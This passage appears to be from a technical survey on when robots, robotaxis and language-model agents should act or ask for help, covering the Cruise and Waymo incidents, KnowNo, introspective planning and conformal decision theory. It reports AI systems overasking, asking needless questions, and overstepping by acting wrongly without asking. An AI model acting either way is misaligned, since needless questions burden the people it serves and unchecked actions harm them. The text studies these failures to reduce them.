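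After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently, and it last labeled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi braked because something the software couldn't identify was in the road ahead. Losing track of her didn't mean she had left the road, so if the software had kept a proper estimate of where she was, it would have assigned a high probability to her being close to the car or under it.

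The software worked out where a collision had occurred from the last positions it had for nearby objects. Just before impact, the car itself hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors, which could detect only one raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. According to Cruise's filing, this led to a less severe response, in which the car pulls over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so it drove on.

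| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 18.6 mph; the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts as her body resists the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds cause the software to stop the car |
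| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

Pulling over was a fallback, meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" away from traffic. Koopman notes that, despite the name, this means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The software had just lost track of the woman, yet its estimate of her position determined whether the fallback kept the car still or moved it.

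Cruise had dealt well with uncertainty about what the car had hit. After a collision, the software treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable person, so it didn't matter that it no longer classified the woman as a pedestrian. But it took no similar precaution about her position. It estimated that she was at the side of the car and chose a maneuver that was safe only if the estimate was right.

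Suppose that driving with a person under the car is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane while someone checks. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 10,000. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. That rate is low because cars in normal traffic rarely hit pedestrians. Just after a car has hit one, the chance that she is underneath is far higher, so the car should not use the per-mile rate to decide whether to move.

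The car could also have got better information by waiting a few seconds. Remote staff connected within five seconds of impact, little more than three seconds after the car first stopped, but by then it was already pulling over. The staff could see and hear what had happened, so they might have kept the car still if it had waited for them. Koopman recommends that robotaxis wait like this after a collision, and suggests that public anger about robotaxis blocking traffic may have influenced Cruise's design.

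The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not label or track them. The car stopped only because its wheels were turning at different speeds. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. According to the recall report, the car would have stayed still after this collision if it had been running the new version. Cruise later described the map error as a contributing factor, not a leading cause.

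A Waymo robotaxi responded differently after it hit a student in Santa Monica. The NTSB reports that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant called 911 and only later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until the police came. The car didn't have to work out by itself whether it was safe to move, though this was an easier case because the student had minor injuries and had already walked away from the car.

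### San Francisco, 2025: too many questions at once

On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo robotaxis stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days later, explains that the cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that this is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests rose sharply, a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

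Waymo's post doesn't give the number of requests, the number of assistants or the length of the delays. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith considers other explanations, which he labels speculation. The cars may have lost their wireless connections, or the software may have rejected everything the assistants could suggest. He also suspects that the industry lacks good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many.

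A backlog can form quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 4,800 an hour. If 1,000 cars each send two requests an hour, the assistants can easily handle all 2,000. If a blackout raises this to 20 requests per car, the total rises to 20,000 an hour, more than four times as many as the assistants can answer.

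A car waiting for an answer doesn't drive on to the next dark signal, so the queue levels off once the cars ask only as fast as the assistants answer. The results below assume evenly spaced requests.

| Requests per car per hour of driving | Wait for an answer | Share of cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 minutes | 2% |
| 10 | 6.5 minutes | 52% |
| 20 | 9.5 minutes | 76% |

At 20 requests an hour, each car drives for 3 minutes and then waits for 9.5. About 760 of the 1,000 cars are stopped at any moment, many of them at intersections. In a real blackout, the stopped cars would also block other cars.

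The operator of this fleet can't tell from an average over ordinary days whether it has enough staff for a blackout, when the same dark signals make every car uncertain at once. If each car's requests were independent of the others', 1,000 cars asking twice an hour would send about 33 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of about 6. The assistants can answer 80 a minute, so chance alone would almost never produce a backlog.

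The threshold for acting without asking therefore has to fall as the wait for help grows. In the flight-booking example, that threshold was 1 − c/(G + L). If the gain G stays at 10, the loss L stays at 100, and the penalty for asking, c, is 1 per minute of waiting, the threshold is 0.995 for a 30-second wait and 0.914 for a 9.5-minute wait. A car that estimates a 95% chance of crossing safely should therefore ask on an ordinary day but cross during the blackout.

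A real collision would be far worse than a loss of 100, so the threshold would be much higher. But the chance of error that the rule accepts, c/(G + L), is still proportional to the wait for an answer, so a wait 19 times as long makes the rule accept 19 times the risk. A blackout is a bad time to accept more risk, because the streets are more dangerous than usual and the software may have less experience of such conditions, so its confidence may be less accurate.

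When a car decides whether to ask for help, it should also count the delay its request causes other cars. In the example, the 40 assistants together finish one request every 0.75 seconds, so each new request delays every later one by 0.75 seconds until the queue clears. If 1,000 more requests arrive before then, one unnecessary question adds a total of 12.5 minutes to other cars' waits. A car that counts only its own delay will ask too often, so the threshold for asking should depend on the state of the whole queue.

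The car can't avoid the problem by waiting, either. The simple rule assigns stopping a value of 0, but a car that stops in an intersection may block an ambulance. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, and he sees the traffic jams as an example of why. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive can be inefficient in such a jam, because an answer can't help the cars behind until the car at the front moves.

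The fleet can also send fewer confirmation requests without accepting more risk, because all the cars are uncertain for the same reason and one piece of information can help them all. Waymo announced an update that tells its cars about regional power failures so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". The company said it had introduced the requests as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

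Taking cars off the road helps too. If each car sends 20 requests an hour, the 40 assistants in the example could serve about 280 cars without a backlog. During the real outage, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

### When the remote assistant is wrong

In Austin, Texas, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly and illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company had found a software problem that could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on. Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and recalled it in December. By then, Texas officials had counted at least 19 violations since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses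 in new incidents* (2026).

More followed, and in one of them a person made the mistake. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On the morning of January 12, a school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

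The Star reports that the robotaxi sent its question because other vehicles were passing the bus. If so, the software treated their passing as evidence that it might not need to stop, even though those drivers were breaking the law. The car had been right to stop, and its request for help led it to reverse that decision.

The software could have treated the answer as another observation. Suppose it was 95% sure that the bus was loading students, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "no", the probability that the bus is loading is

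0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.16.

An empty car loses very little by waiting for a stopped school bus, so a 16% chance of driving past children as they board is a good reason to stay stopped. If assistants are right only 95% of the time, that chance rises to 50%. Their accuracy could fall if a long queue makes them hurry, so slow answers may also be wrong more often.

A car that weighs its assistants' advice and can overrule it may reject good advice and stay stuck, which is the drawback Smith raised about the blackout. How much weight the car should give the advice depends on the harm each mistake would do. A car that wrongly refuses to move at a dark signal may hold up a whole street, whereas one that waits too long for a school bus causes only a short delay.

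The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March 2026. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that a Waymo car had passed another Austin school bus on March 25. School Bus Fleet reported that a Senate investigation had raised concerns about the industry's use of remote assistants.

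A second opinion would help in doubtful cases if it were independent of the first. If another assistant, also right 99% of the time, independently answered "no", the chance that the bus was loading would fall from 16% to 0.2%. But two assistants who watch the same unclear video are likely to make the same mistake, so the second answer may add little information.

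## KnowNo: a robot that asks when more than one plan remains plausible

The rules for asking in the earlier sections use the agent's estimate of the probability that it is right, so an agent that overestimates this probability asks too rarely. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced KnowNo, short for "Know When You Don't Know", in *Robots That Ask For Help* and tested it on robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. This planning method works around the overestimate without correcting it, by setting the threshold for asking based on how much confidence a language model assigned to the right answer in past cases.

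In KnowNo's main example, a person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The instruction doesn't specify which bowl, and the metal one could start a fire, so the robot should ask. But if it asked about every instruction, it would save the person little work.

### From a list of plans to a prediction set

The robot first describes in text what it sees. A language model uses this description and the instruction to list four different next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the list, and prompts the model for the letter of the right option. The probability the model assigns to each letter is its confidence in that option.

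Ren and colleagues use letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, so a long description of a good plan may score lower than a short description of a bad one. When they scored whole sentences instead, in simulated tasks with vague quantities such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help every time, compared with 79% of the time with letters.

*Conformal prediction* turns these confidences into a prediction set. It needs a calibration set of N past scenarios in which someone has marked the right option. Each scenario gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly. For an acceptable error rate ε, the cut-off q is the kth smallest score, where

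k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. In a new scenario, the prediction set contains every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q.

Suppose there are nine calibration scenarios and the acceptable error rate is 20%.

| Scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the right option | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
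| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Here k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. The eighth smallest score is 0.70, so the prediction set contains every option with a confidence of at least 0.30.

A person asks for a Coke when a Coke, a Sprite and a sponge are on the counter. The model's confidence is 0.80 for fetching the Coke, 0.12 for the Sprite, 0.05 for the sponge and less for the other two options. Only the Coke passes the threshold, so the robot fetches it. With the two bowls, the model's confidence is 0.48 for the plastic bowl, 0.41 for the metal one and at most 0.05 for any other option. Both bowls pass, so the robot asks which one to use.

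When the robot asks, it offers the person only the options in the set. If "an option not listed here" is the right choice, the person supplies the missing action. If the set leaves out the right choice, the person stops the robot.

### Why unreliable confidence is good enough

The set contains the right option exactly when the new scenario's score is no higher than the cut-off. Suppose the new scenario comes from the same source as the nine in the calibration set. If we sort all ten scores, the new one is equally likely to land in any of the ten places, so the probability that it is among the eight smallest, and therefore no higher than the cut-off, is 8/10. Ties can only raise this. In general, the probability that the set contains the right option, called its *coverage*, is at least k/(N + 1), which is never less than 1 − ε.

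KnowNo's guarantee comes from coverage, because the robot's plan fails only when the set leaves out the right option. If the set contains that option, the robot either takes it or learns it from the person.

This argument uses only the order of the scores, so it holds even if the model's confidence is badly miscalibrated. Squaring every confidence in the example would lower the threshold from 0.30 to 0.09 and leave every prediction set the same. Other errors make the robot ask more often. Suppose the model had been confidently wrong in three calibration scenarios, with confidences of only 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 in the right option. Coverage would still be 80%, but the threshold would fall to 0.03. The Coke, the Sprite and the sponge would all pass, and the robot would ask a needless question.

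Ren and colleagues saw this effect when they replaced their usual language model, Google's PaLM 2, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to favor options D and E over A and B regardless of their content. KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

The calibration set also has to be large enough. A target of 95% requires at least 19 scenarios, because with fewer, k is larger than N and the prediction set has to include every option. Even with enough scenarios, the promised coverage is an average over the calibration sets a designer might collect. In the example with nine scenarios, there is about a 20% chance that the actual coverage is below 70%. Ren and colleagues use 400 scenarios and adjust ε until they can be 99% sure of reaching the target. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating for about 89%. Labeling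 the scenarios took them an hour and a half for one-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones.

### Tasks with several steps

If a robot has 85% coverage at each of three independent steps, its coverage for the whole task is 61%. Allowing a 5% error rate at each step would bring that back to about 85%, but Ren and colleagues consider this kind of correction too conservative. The steps also aren't independent, because what the robot sees at one step depends on what it did before.

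KnowNo therefore treats the whole sequence as one case. In calibration, it assigns each sequence the model's lowest confidence in the right option at any step. If the confidences were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the sequence's value is 0.4. KnowNo then calculates a threshold from these values as before.

During a task, the robot can't see the later steps yet, but it can apply the same threshold at each step as it comes. The lowest confidence in a sequence is above the threshold exactly when every confidence in it is, so the sets built step by step together contain exactly the sequences that the robot would have accepted with the whole task in view.

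The guarantee holds even though the calibration sequences include only situations that follow correct steps, while a robot may make a mistake and end up somewhere unfamiliar. As long as each set has contained the right option, the robot has taken the right steps, alone or with help, and faces the kind of situation that the calibration covered. Once a set leaves out the right option, the task already counts as a failure.

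Longer tasks lead to more questions because a longer sequence is more likely to contain a step at which the model has low confidence in the right option. If that confidence falls below 0.30 at 10% of steps, it does so at least once in 27% of sequences with three independent steps. The threshold has to be low enough for these sequences, and the lower threshold applies at every step, so more options pass it and the robot asks more often.

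### What the experiments found

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to whether a simulated person liked them. The language model was given only some of the person's preferences, so it often had to guess or ask. Ren and colleagues set the target at 75% and ran 50 trials with KnowNo and 50 with an uncalibrated baseline, which adds options, starting with the most confident, until their combined confidence passes a chosen level. They tuned that level so both methods would choose the right plan equally often in simulation.

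| Method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Uncalibrated baseline | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

With 50 trials, the success rates have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the difference between 74% and 72% could easily be due to chance. The gain over a robot that never asks is much larger. KnowNo's advantage over the baseline is asking fewer questions. With the same nominal target of 75%, the baseline would have asked at 87% of steps.

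Even so, somebody had to be available in almost every trial. If each trial has three steps, one for each food, KnowNo asked about 1.7 questions per trial. It completed 36 more tasks in every hundred than the robot without help, so it asked almost five questions for each additional success. Asking that often is worthwhile only if a failure is at least about five times as bad as a question.

A second robot worked in an office kitchen, where some instructions were ambiguous or unsafe. KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, and asked for help in 67% of cases. The baseline had the same success rate but asked in 81%. KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of plan. The robot completed 76% of the tasks, mainly because it carried out its chosen action successfully only about 86% of the time.

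### What the guarantee doesn't cover

A robot with a guaranteed success rate of 85% may be wrong much more often when it acts without asking. Suppose it asks in 60% of cases and acts alone in the other 40%. It can fail in up to 15% of all cases, and nothing in the guarantee prevents all these failures from happening when it acts alone. The share of its unaided actions that are wrong could therefore be as high as

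0.15/0.40 = 37.5%.

This limit gets weaker as the robot asks more often. If it asks in 85% of cases or more, every one of its unaided actions could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The person can stop the robot when a set of several options leaves out the right one, but nobody checks a set that contains a single wrong option. With the payoffs from the flight-booking example, an agent that was wrong in 37.5% of its unaided actions would lose an average of 31.25 each time it acted alone. Designers should therefore measure the error rate for unaided actions separately, using labeled scenarios that they didn't use to set the threshold.

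The guarantee also covers an average success rate across different kinds of request. If one request in ten is hazardous, a robot that handles 93% of ordinary requests correctly but only 13% of hazardous ones still has an overall success rate of 85%.

One kitchen scenario shows how this can happen. A person told the robot to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two sodas and two drawers. KnowNo's prediction set contained only one plan, to put the Coke in the top drawer. The person happened to want that, so it counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the single-plan set to the language model's bias toward top drawers. If half the people who give this instruction mean the other drawer, the robot will fail them without asking, and it can still meet its target if it does well enough on other requests.

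The calculation also assumes that new scenarios come from the same source as the calibration set. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) tested KnowNo on 100 scenarios with unfamiliar objects and instructions. The target success rate was 85%, and KnowNo achieved 80% with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4. The shortfall with GPT-3.5 could be due to chance. However, these were still simple household requests, and a robot that moves from a kitchen to a workshop may do much worse.

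Liang and colleagues also tested KnowNo on a set of scenarios in which safety mattered. With GPT-4, it had a success rate of 83%, but 64% of its prediction sets included an unsafe option. In those cases, the robot would offer a choice like the metal bowl as reasonable, and only the person's judgment would prevent an accident.

The guarantee assumes that this judgment is always right. If people choose wrongly in 10% of the cases they are asked about, and the robot asks in 60% of cases, its success rate falls by up to 6 percentage points. Setting a lower ε doesn't solve this, because the robot then asks the same people about more cases.

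The language model also plans from a text description that it can't check. In the sorting experiment, the object detector often confused dark toys such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so Ren and colleagues never put them in the same scene. If the detector mislabels an object, the planner may assign high confidence to a plan for something that isn't there. As in Uber's test car, any uncertainty about what the object is gets lost before the planner chooses.

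KnowNo also doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. With a threshold of 0.30, the robot will put the metal bowl in the microwave if its confidence is 0.75 in that plan and below 0.30 in every other option. It will ask whether to bring a Coke or a Sprite if its confidence in each is 0.45, even if the person would be happy with either. If a designer lowers ε to make the microwave mistake less likely, the robot will also ask more questions about soda. The robot can't look for more information itself. When both bowls are plausible, it always asks a person, even if turning one over would show whether it is safe to heat.

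### Asking fewer needless questions

Liang and colleagues try to give the model better grounds for its confidence before applying conformal prediction. In their method, introspective planning, people mark the valid options in 400 training tasks, and a language model explains why they are valid. When the robot gets a new instruction, the program adds the three most similar tasks and their explanations to the prompt. The model then reasons about the new options in the same way. It can either name the valid ones directly or provide confidences for conformal prediction.

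Three other metrics measure errors that the usual success rate misses. If a person asks for a soda and the robot offers a Coke, a Sprite and an apple, the set of options counts as a success because it contains what the person wants, even though an apple isn't a soda. The *exact set rate* is how often the set contains all the valid options and nothing else. *Overasking* is how often the robot asks when the instruction is clear. *Overstepping* is how often a robot that doesn't ask is wrong or overconfident.

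This table gives their results for GPT-4 on 200 household tasks, some of them involving safety. The target for both conformal methods was 85%.

| Method | Success | Asks for help | Overasking | Overstepping | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| Introspective planning with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| Introspective planning, direct answer | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0% | 3.8% | 93.0% |

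Introspective planning nearly eliminated needless questions without reducing the success rate. The drop was even larger with GPT-3.5, where overasking fell from 88.5% to 9.0%. The overstepping rates are harder to interpret because they include lucky guesses as well as wrong actions. In a related test, one method overstepped about 11 times in 200 tasks but failed only 6 times.

The version without conformal prediction got the best results. Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because a direct answer comes with no guarantee of success. But testing can also provide some assurance. If a robot succeeds in 193 of 200 randomly chosen tasks, we can be 99% confident that its true success rate is at least 92%, as long as future tasks come from the same source. Conformal prediction relies on the same assumption. Its advantage is that a designer can choose the success rate in advance. The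 target here was only 85%, which may explain part of the gap in success rates, but not why the conformal version produced fewer exact sets.

The number of joint plans for a team of robots grows exponentially with the size of the team. If each of four robots can choose from ten actions, there are 10,000 combinations to score. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) have the robots choose one after another, each with its own prediction set, so each robot scores only ten actions. If a robot has more than one plausible action, the team can try again in a different order before asking a person for help. Because each robot has its own set, the person can also see which one needs help.

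### Calibrating decisions instead of predictions

A prediction set can be large for reasons that don't affect the decision. For example, a delivery robot may be unsure where a pedestrian on the far side of a square is going, although she will be nowhere near its path. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, avoid this by adjusting the robot's decisions directly. A single number, λ, determines how boldly it acts. After each step, the robot observes its loss ℓ, which is between 0 and 1, and updates λ:

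λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

where ε is the acceptable average loss and η sets the speed of adjustment. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a step without any loss raises λ by 0.005, and a step with a loss of 1 lowers it by 0.095. It takes 19 good steps to make up for one bad one, so the robot becomes more cautious whenever it fails more than once in twenty steps.

Adding up the updates shows that the average loss after t steps is exactly

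ε + (λ₁ − λ_{t+1})/(ηt).

The average can therefore stay well above ε only if λ keeps falling. Lekeufack and colleagues assume that this can't happen, because below some level, λ_safe, the robot is cautious enough to keep its average loss over any K steps within ε. The average loss is then at most

ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

If λ starts 1 above the safe level and K is 1, the limit in the example is 0.16 after 100 steps and 0.061 after 1,000.

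Unlike KnowNo's guarantee, this one doesn't require the future to resemble the past, and it holds even if an adversary chooses what happens next. But it needs a cautious setting that is in fact safe, and it limits only the robot's average loss so far. This suits a robot that picks items from a conveyor belt, another of Lekeufack and colleagues' examples. In 1,000 simulated runs, the method kept failed grasps to at most 5% by adjusting the belt's speed, and did as well as a rule that was given the best speed from the start. The guarantee is much less suitable when a single mistake is irreversible, as in the catastrophes that Plaut and colleagues study.

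Lekeufack and colleagues also used a video of real pedestrians to simulate a robot crossing a busy area. The aim was to keep an average distance of at least 2 meters from the nearest person. They compared their method with a planner that avoids prediction sets drawn around the pedestrians' future positions.

| Planner | Time to reach the goal | Collision | Average distance from nearest person |
|---|---|---|---|
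| Ignores pedestrians | 8.6 s | Yes | 4.1 m |
| Avoids prediction sets (three settings) | 24.7–27.2 s | Yes, in all three | 4.6–5.2 m |
| Adjusts decisions, η = 50 | 20.0 s | Yes | 3.3 m |
| Adjusts decisions, η = 100 to 1,000 | 16.2–17.4 s | No | 3.6–4.0 m |
| Always as cautious as possible | Never | No | 6.3 m |

The new method was about 29% faster than the planner with prediction sets. When that planner mispredicted one distant pedestrian, it enlarged its prediction sets, which often blocked the robot's path completely. Standing still wasn't safe, because pedestrians sometimes walked into the robot.

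The table also shows that average distance is a poor measure of safety. Every planner, including the one that ignored pedestrians, kept an average distance of more than 3 meters, yet several hit someone. The new method avoided collisions only when it adjusted quickly enough, and a designer can't tell from the guarantee how quick that is. All these results come from one route through one recorded scene.

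### When the robot doesn't have the skill

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whichever plan it chooses. But if a robot knows which hole a block should go into and can't put it there, asking the person about the hole won't help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that distinguishes this inability from an unclear instruction.

The robot's control software proposes ten possible movements. A learned model of the world predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, describes each outcome in words. A second vision-language model judges which descriptions match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option. Conformal prediction uses the second model's confidence in each option to produce a set of options, which determines what the robot does next.

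| Prediction set | Response |
|---|---|
| One movement | Carry it out |
| Several options | Ask the person a question, then judge the options again |
| Only "none of the above" | Ask the person to take over the controls, and learn from the corrections |

Yuan and colleagues also change how the system calculates confidence. Suppose a person asks for the block to go into the hole on the side of her dominant hand, and all ten possible movements lead to the right-hand hole. Comparing the options directly would give near certainty that they match her request. The system instead lists what she might mean, estimates the probability of each meaning, and judges the options separately under each one. If there is a 10% chance that she is left-handed, "none of the above" gets a confidence of about 10%, because none of the movements would suit a left-handed person.

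Yuan and colleagues also calibrate more strictly. When several options fit the instruction, KnowNo's set only has to contain one of them, whereas theirs should contain them all, because they calibrate on the valid option with the lowest confidence. This discourages the robot from guessing a preference the person hasn't stated, as KnowNo did with the drawer.

The researchers tested KnowNo on two tasks with a real robot arm and one in simulation, with a target success rate of 85%. The table shows how often the robot completed the task after an ambiguous instruction.

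| Method | Cup into a bin | Block into a hole | Nut onto a peg (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control software alone | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| With an uncalibrated model choosing the movement | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| With calibration and questions | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| After learning from corrections | 80% | 70% | 65% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so a difference of 15 points is three trials. Still, calibration and questions improved the results on all three tasks, as did learning. The benefit was smaller when instructions were clear. In the simulated task, the success rate after clear instructions fell from 65% to 60% with calibration and questions, then rose to 70% after learning.

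The system also needed less physical help than two other methods of learning from corrections. In the cup task, people controlled the robot for about 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when they could step in whenever they wanted and 16% when the robot asked for help because several versions of its control software gave different outputs. These figures count a spoken question as one step of physical control, so the advantage would shrink if people found answering a question more burdensome than controlling the robot for a step.

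The final success rates, averaged over clear and ambiguous instructions, were 85% for the cup, 72.5% for the block and 67.5% for the nut. The two lower rates may still be consistent with the guarantee, which also counts a justified request for help as a correct choice. But the guarantee assumes that the world model predicts outcomes correctly and that the descriptions are accurate. Yuan and colleagues say that their world model had trouble with precise contact between objects, which matters for blocks and nuts, so the system may fail to detect that the robot lacks a skill.

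Yuan and colleagues also have to recalibrate after each round of learning, because the robot's movements then come from a different source than the ones in the calibration set.

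## Language-model agents choosing to answer, look further or decline

In KnowNo, a program outside the language model compares the model's confidence with a threshold to decide when to ask for help. Many language-model agents have no such program, so the model itself chooses whether to answer, use a tool or ask for help. Several studies from 2026 compare these choices with the best ones available. They find that some agents give forecasts that nobody could make reliably, and others pay for help that costs more than a right answer is worth.

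### Boxes with a price on each look

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses tasks in which every look reduces the final reward. In the simplest one, one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1, and each box has a known probability of containing it. The agent can check a box, which always reveals whether the prize is there, or commit to one and end the game. Each check multiplies the reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1, so an agent that commits to the right box after t checks gets γ^t. A wrong choice earns nothing.

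The agent only has to consider the likeliest box. If that box has the prize with probability q, committing to it is worth q. Checking it first is worth

γ(q + (1 − q)V),

where V is the value of the remaining boxes if this one is empty. The agent works out V in the same way, and V is 1 when only one box is left.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and γ is 0.2. Committing to the second box is worth 0.68. If the agent checks that box first and finds it empty, the third box has a probability of 0.28/0.32 = 0.875, so checking is worth 0.2 × (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.875) = 0.192, and the agent should commit at once. If γ were 0.9, checking would be worth 0.871 and the agent should look first. The two options are worth the same when γ is about 0.708.

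Ding and colleagues also give a shorter rule, under which an agent commits when the probability is greater than γ. The rule is exact with two boxes left, but with three it can make an agent check when it should commit. For example, when γ is 0.7, an agent following the rule would check the 0.68 box, although checking is worth 0.672 and committing is worth 0.68.

Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba, played 100 of these games with varying probabilities and discounts.

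| Probabilities in the prompt | Reasoning before each step | Games played like the best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11% | 0.441 |
| No | Yes | 23% | 0.476 |
| Yes | No | 20% | 0.436 |
| Yes | Yes | 94% | 0.625 |
| Best policy | — | 100% | 0.649 |

A model that doesn't know the probabilities can match the best policy only by luck, so the first two rows are weak evidence of how well it reasons. In one game with the probabilities above, the model assumed that all three boxes were equally likely and correctly concluded that it should commit at once. It then picked the first box, which had a 4% chance.

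The difference between 20% and 94% is more informative because the model had the same probabilities in both cases. When it couldn't reason first, it checked the 4% box in that game, then the 68% box, and then committed to the third box for a reward of 0.04.

### Searching for facts and guessing file formats

Real tasks rarely come with probabilities, so Ding and colleagues estimate them separately and add the estimates to the prompt. They call this method Calibrate-Then-Act.

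In a question-answering task, the model can answer from memory or retrieve a document first, but retrieving multiplies its reward by a discount factor γ. It should therefore retrieve only if γ times its accuracy with a document is greater than its accuracy without one. Accuracy with a document averaged about 58%, so when γ is 0.4, the model should retrieve only if its confidence in answering from memory is below about 23% (0.4 × 58%). At first, the model's stated confidence was too poorly calibrated to use for this decision, with an expected calibration error of 0.618. Rescaling it using the results of earlier questions reduced the error to 0.029.

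Over 1,000 questions, the model earned an average of 0.283 per question when it reasoned without the estimates and 0.293 with them, compared with 0.226 for never retrieving and 0.213 for always retrieving. Its choices followed the threshold much more closely with the estimates, but the 0.01 gain is small enough that some of it could be chance.

In the coding task, the agent must answer a question about a data file whose format it doesn't know. It can test one feature of the format, such as the character that separates the columns, or guess the format and run its code. Either action reduces the reward. A tiny separate model learned to use clues in the file's name to estimate probabilities for the format's features. Its best guess was right for 67% of features on average.

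| Agent | Reward without estimates | Reward with estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.259 | 0.268 |

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, helped more than the estimates did. But the agent trained without estimates learned to always run a test before its first attempt at the code, even when the penalty for an attempt was half that for a test. It also didn't learn to use the link between file names and formats, though the training data contained it. With estimates, the agent more often attempted the code immediately when the penalty for an attempt was low.

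Even the agent trained with estimates could choose badly. In an example that Ding and colleagues present as weighing costs against uncertainty, the estimates were 85% for the column separator, 59% for the type of quotation mark and 61% for whether to skip the first row. Each test multiplied the reward by 0.77 and each attempt by 0.35. The agent first tested the quotation mark and the separator, although it had least reason to doubt the separator. If a failed attempt gives no clue to what was wrong, testing the other two features and trusting the separator gives an expected reward of about 0.186. After the tests it chose, the agent could expect at most 0.160.

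### A separate model for the belief

An agent on a long task also has to update its probabilities as it learns more. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models. One maintains the agent's belief as a list of short claims, such as where an object is or which rooms connect, and labels each on a seven-step scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". The other chooses actions. Its input is the goal, the list and the latest observation, without the full history, so the input stays about the same length however long the task takes.

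The two models train together but get different rewards. The action model earns a reward only for completing the task. The belief model's reward also depends on whether its claims are accurate and consistent with what the agent has observed, as judged by a third language model.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of text-based game, after training it on only one of them. The table gives the average percentage of games won, with two small models as starting points.

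| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3 | 65.3 |
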